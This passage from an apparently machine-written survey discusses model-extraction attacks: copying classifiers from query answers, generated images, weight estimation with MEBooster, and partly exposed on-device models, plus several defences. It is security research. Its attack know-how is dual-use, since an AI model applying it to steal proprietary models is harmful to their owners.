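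The target's answers may be no more useful than ordinary labels if the thief already has suitable data. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave a thief different shares of the target's own training set. The copy reached 79.2% accuracy with 10% of CIFAR-10 and 92.1% with half of it, compared with the target's 95.5%. Training on the true labels worked about as well as training on the target's labels. When the target gave a probability for every class instead of a single label, accuracy rose by about 4% if the thief had little data, but did not rise if the thief had more.

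Shafran and colleagues conclude that such a thief saves only the cost of labelling, and that paying people to label the pictures may be cheaper than querying the target. Their analysis excludes side channels. Unlike the target's answers, stolen weights contain some of what the target learned from data that the thief doesn't have.

A thief without any real pictures can try to generate artificial ones. Oliynyk and colleagues used a public image generator to make 45,000 pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, then trained a ResNet-18, starting from ImageNet weights, on the target model's labels for them. It reached 74 to 79% accuracy on real pictures. A public generator can produce realistic pictures of cats and lorries, but it may not be able to do so for an unusual industrial or medical task.

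### Estimating the weights from queries

A target's answers to queries also reveal something about its weights. *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents MEBooster, which estimates some of the target's weights from a small number of queries and uses the estimates as the copy's starting point. The copy then trains on further answers in the usual way.

The estimates come from averages over many inputs. Suppose a single ReLU neuron has weights (2, −1) and no bias, and its two inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the neuron's output by its first input and averaging over many examples gives 1, and doing the same with the second input gives −0.5. These averages are exactly half the weights, so doubling them recovers the neuron.

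This is much harder with real networks because their outputs combine many neurons, so the thief needs more complicated averages to separate them. The method also requires knowing how the inputs are distributed, and pictures don't follow a simple bell curve, so Xiao and colleagues train another model to approximate the distribution. They also make the copy's layers wider than the target's so that the copy can hold several estimates at once, and adjust the size of the weights. After the usual training, they fine-tune the copy on all the collected answers to try to match more neurons in the upper layers.

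In the best case, MEBooster raised fidelity by 58.10% over the same attack without it. Xiao and colleagues' introduction doesn't make clear whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. Since a copy can agree with the target on at most 100% of inputs, the one made without MEBooster must have been poor, with fidelity of at most 63% if the gain is relative and 42% if it is in points. The best case also combines the estimated weights with the wider layers and the final fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much the starting point contributed.

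MEBooster needs output probabilities from the target model, some knowledge of its design and enough suitable inputs. A thief who uses a side channel may not need the model's outputs but does need access to the hardware. The two methods could be combined, since queries could help correct errors in weights recovered from noisy measurements.

Owners can make such estimates less useful. Xiao and colleagues propose making the target harder to copy by training it to have larger weights, and report that this reduced fidelity by up to 58.81%.

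### Combining public weights with exposed ones

A thief can combine several of these resources when a model on a phone or other device is only partly shielded. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) studies a thief with the same resources as in Li and colleagues' *TEESlice* experiments: the layers the owner leaves outside the protected part of the processor, a public model to stand in for the shielded layers, and a small dataset.

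In *TEESlice*, the exposed weights seemed to add 74 points to the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ResNet-18 copy that lacked only the first four layers, but the baseline of 19.9% from public weights alone looked too low. Oliynyk and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached about 82% from public weights with 1,000 pictures. Measured against 82%, the exposed weights added about 12 points. With fewer than 500 pictures, as in *TEESlice*, a well-trained baseline would presumably score somewhat below 82%, so the gain would be a little larger than 12 points.

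*No Privacy Left Outside* also proposes a defence in which the owner keeps an unchanged public model in the exposed part and trains small private additions that stay in the protected part. A thief who copies the exposed weights gets only the public model, which they could have downloaded. They would still have to learn the owner's task from their own data or from the target's answers.

### Where stolen weights are hardest to replace

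An attacker has little reason to steal a model trained on everyday photographs, because good public weights exist and more pictures are easy to find. Theft makes more sense when a company has trained a model on its own private data for a task that public models cover poorly. Zhang and colleagues expect attacks to be more likely and more harmful in such cases, and their copies made without stolen weights also did worst on these tasks.

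The thief's options depend on the form of the data. P2W's diabetes network takes nine measurements from a medical record in a fixed order, so a public network trained on other measurements would be of little use as a starting point. With only 45 records and no suitable public network, the thief has few alternatives to the stolen weights besides a simple classifier that needs no pre-training.

For brain recordings, there are more public models to start from. Chen and colleagues tested 30 of them on 57 tasks and found that the models outperformed specialised networks on most tasks. These models take raw recordings as input, whereas P2W's EEG network takes 19 numbers, so a thief couldn't load one model's weights into the other. But a thief who had the raw recordings could fine-tune a public model on them instead of measuring the power use of someone else's chip.

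Specialised weights are valuable only in the area they were trained for. A rival that steals a network trained to detect one rare fault in a company's machines may avoid collecting thousands of examples if it uses the same machines. If its machines are different, a general public model could well be a better starting point.
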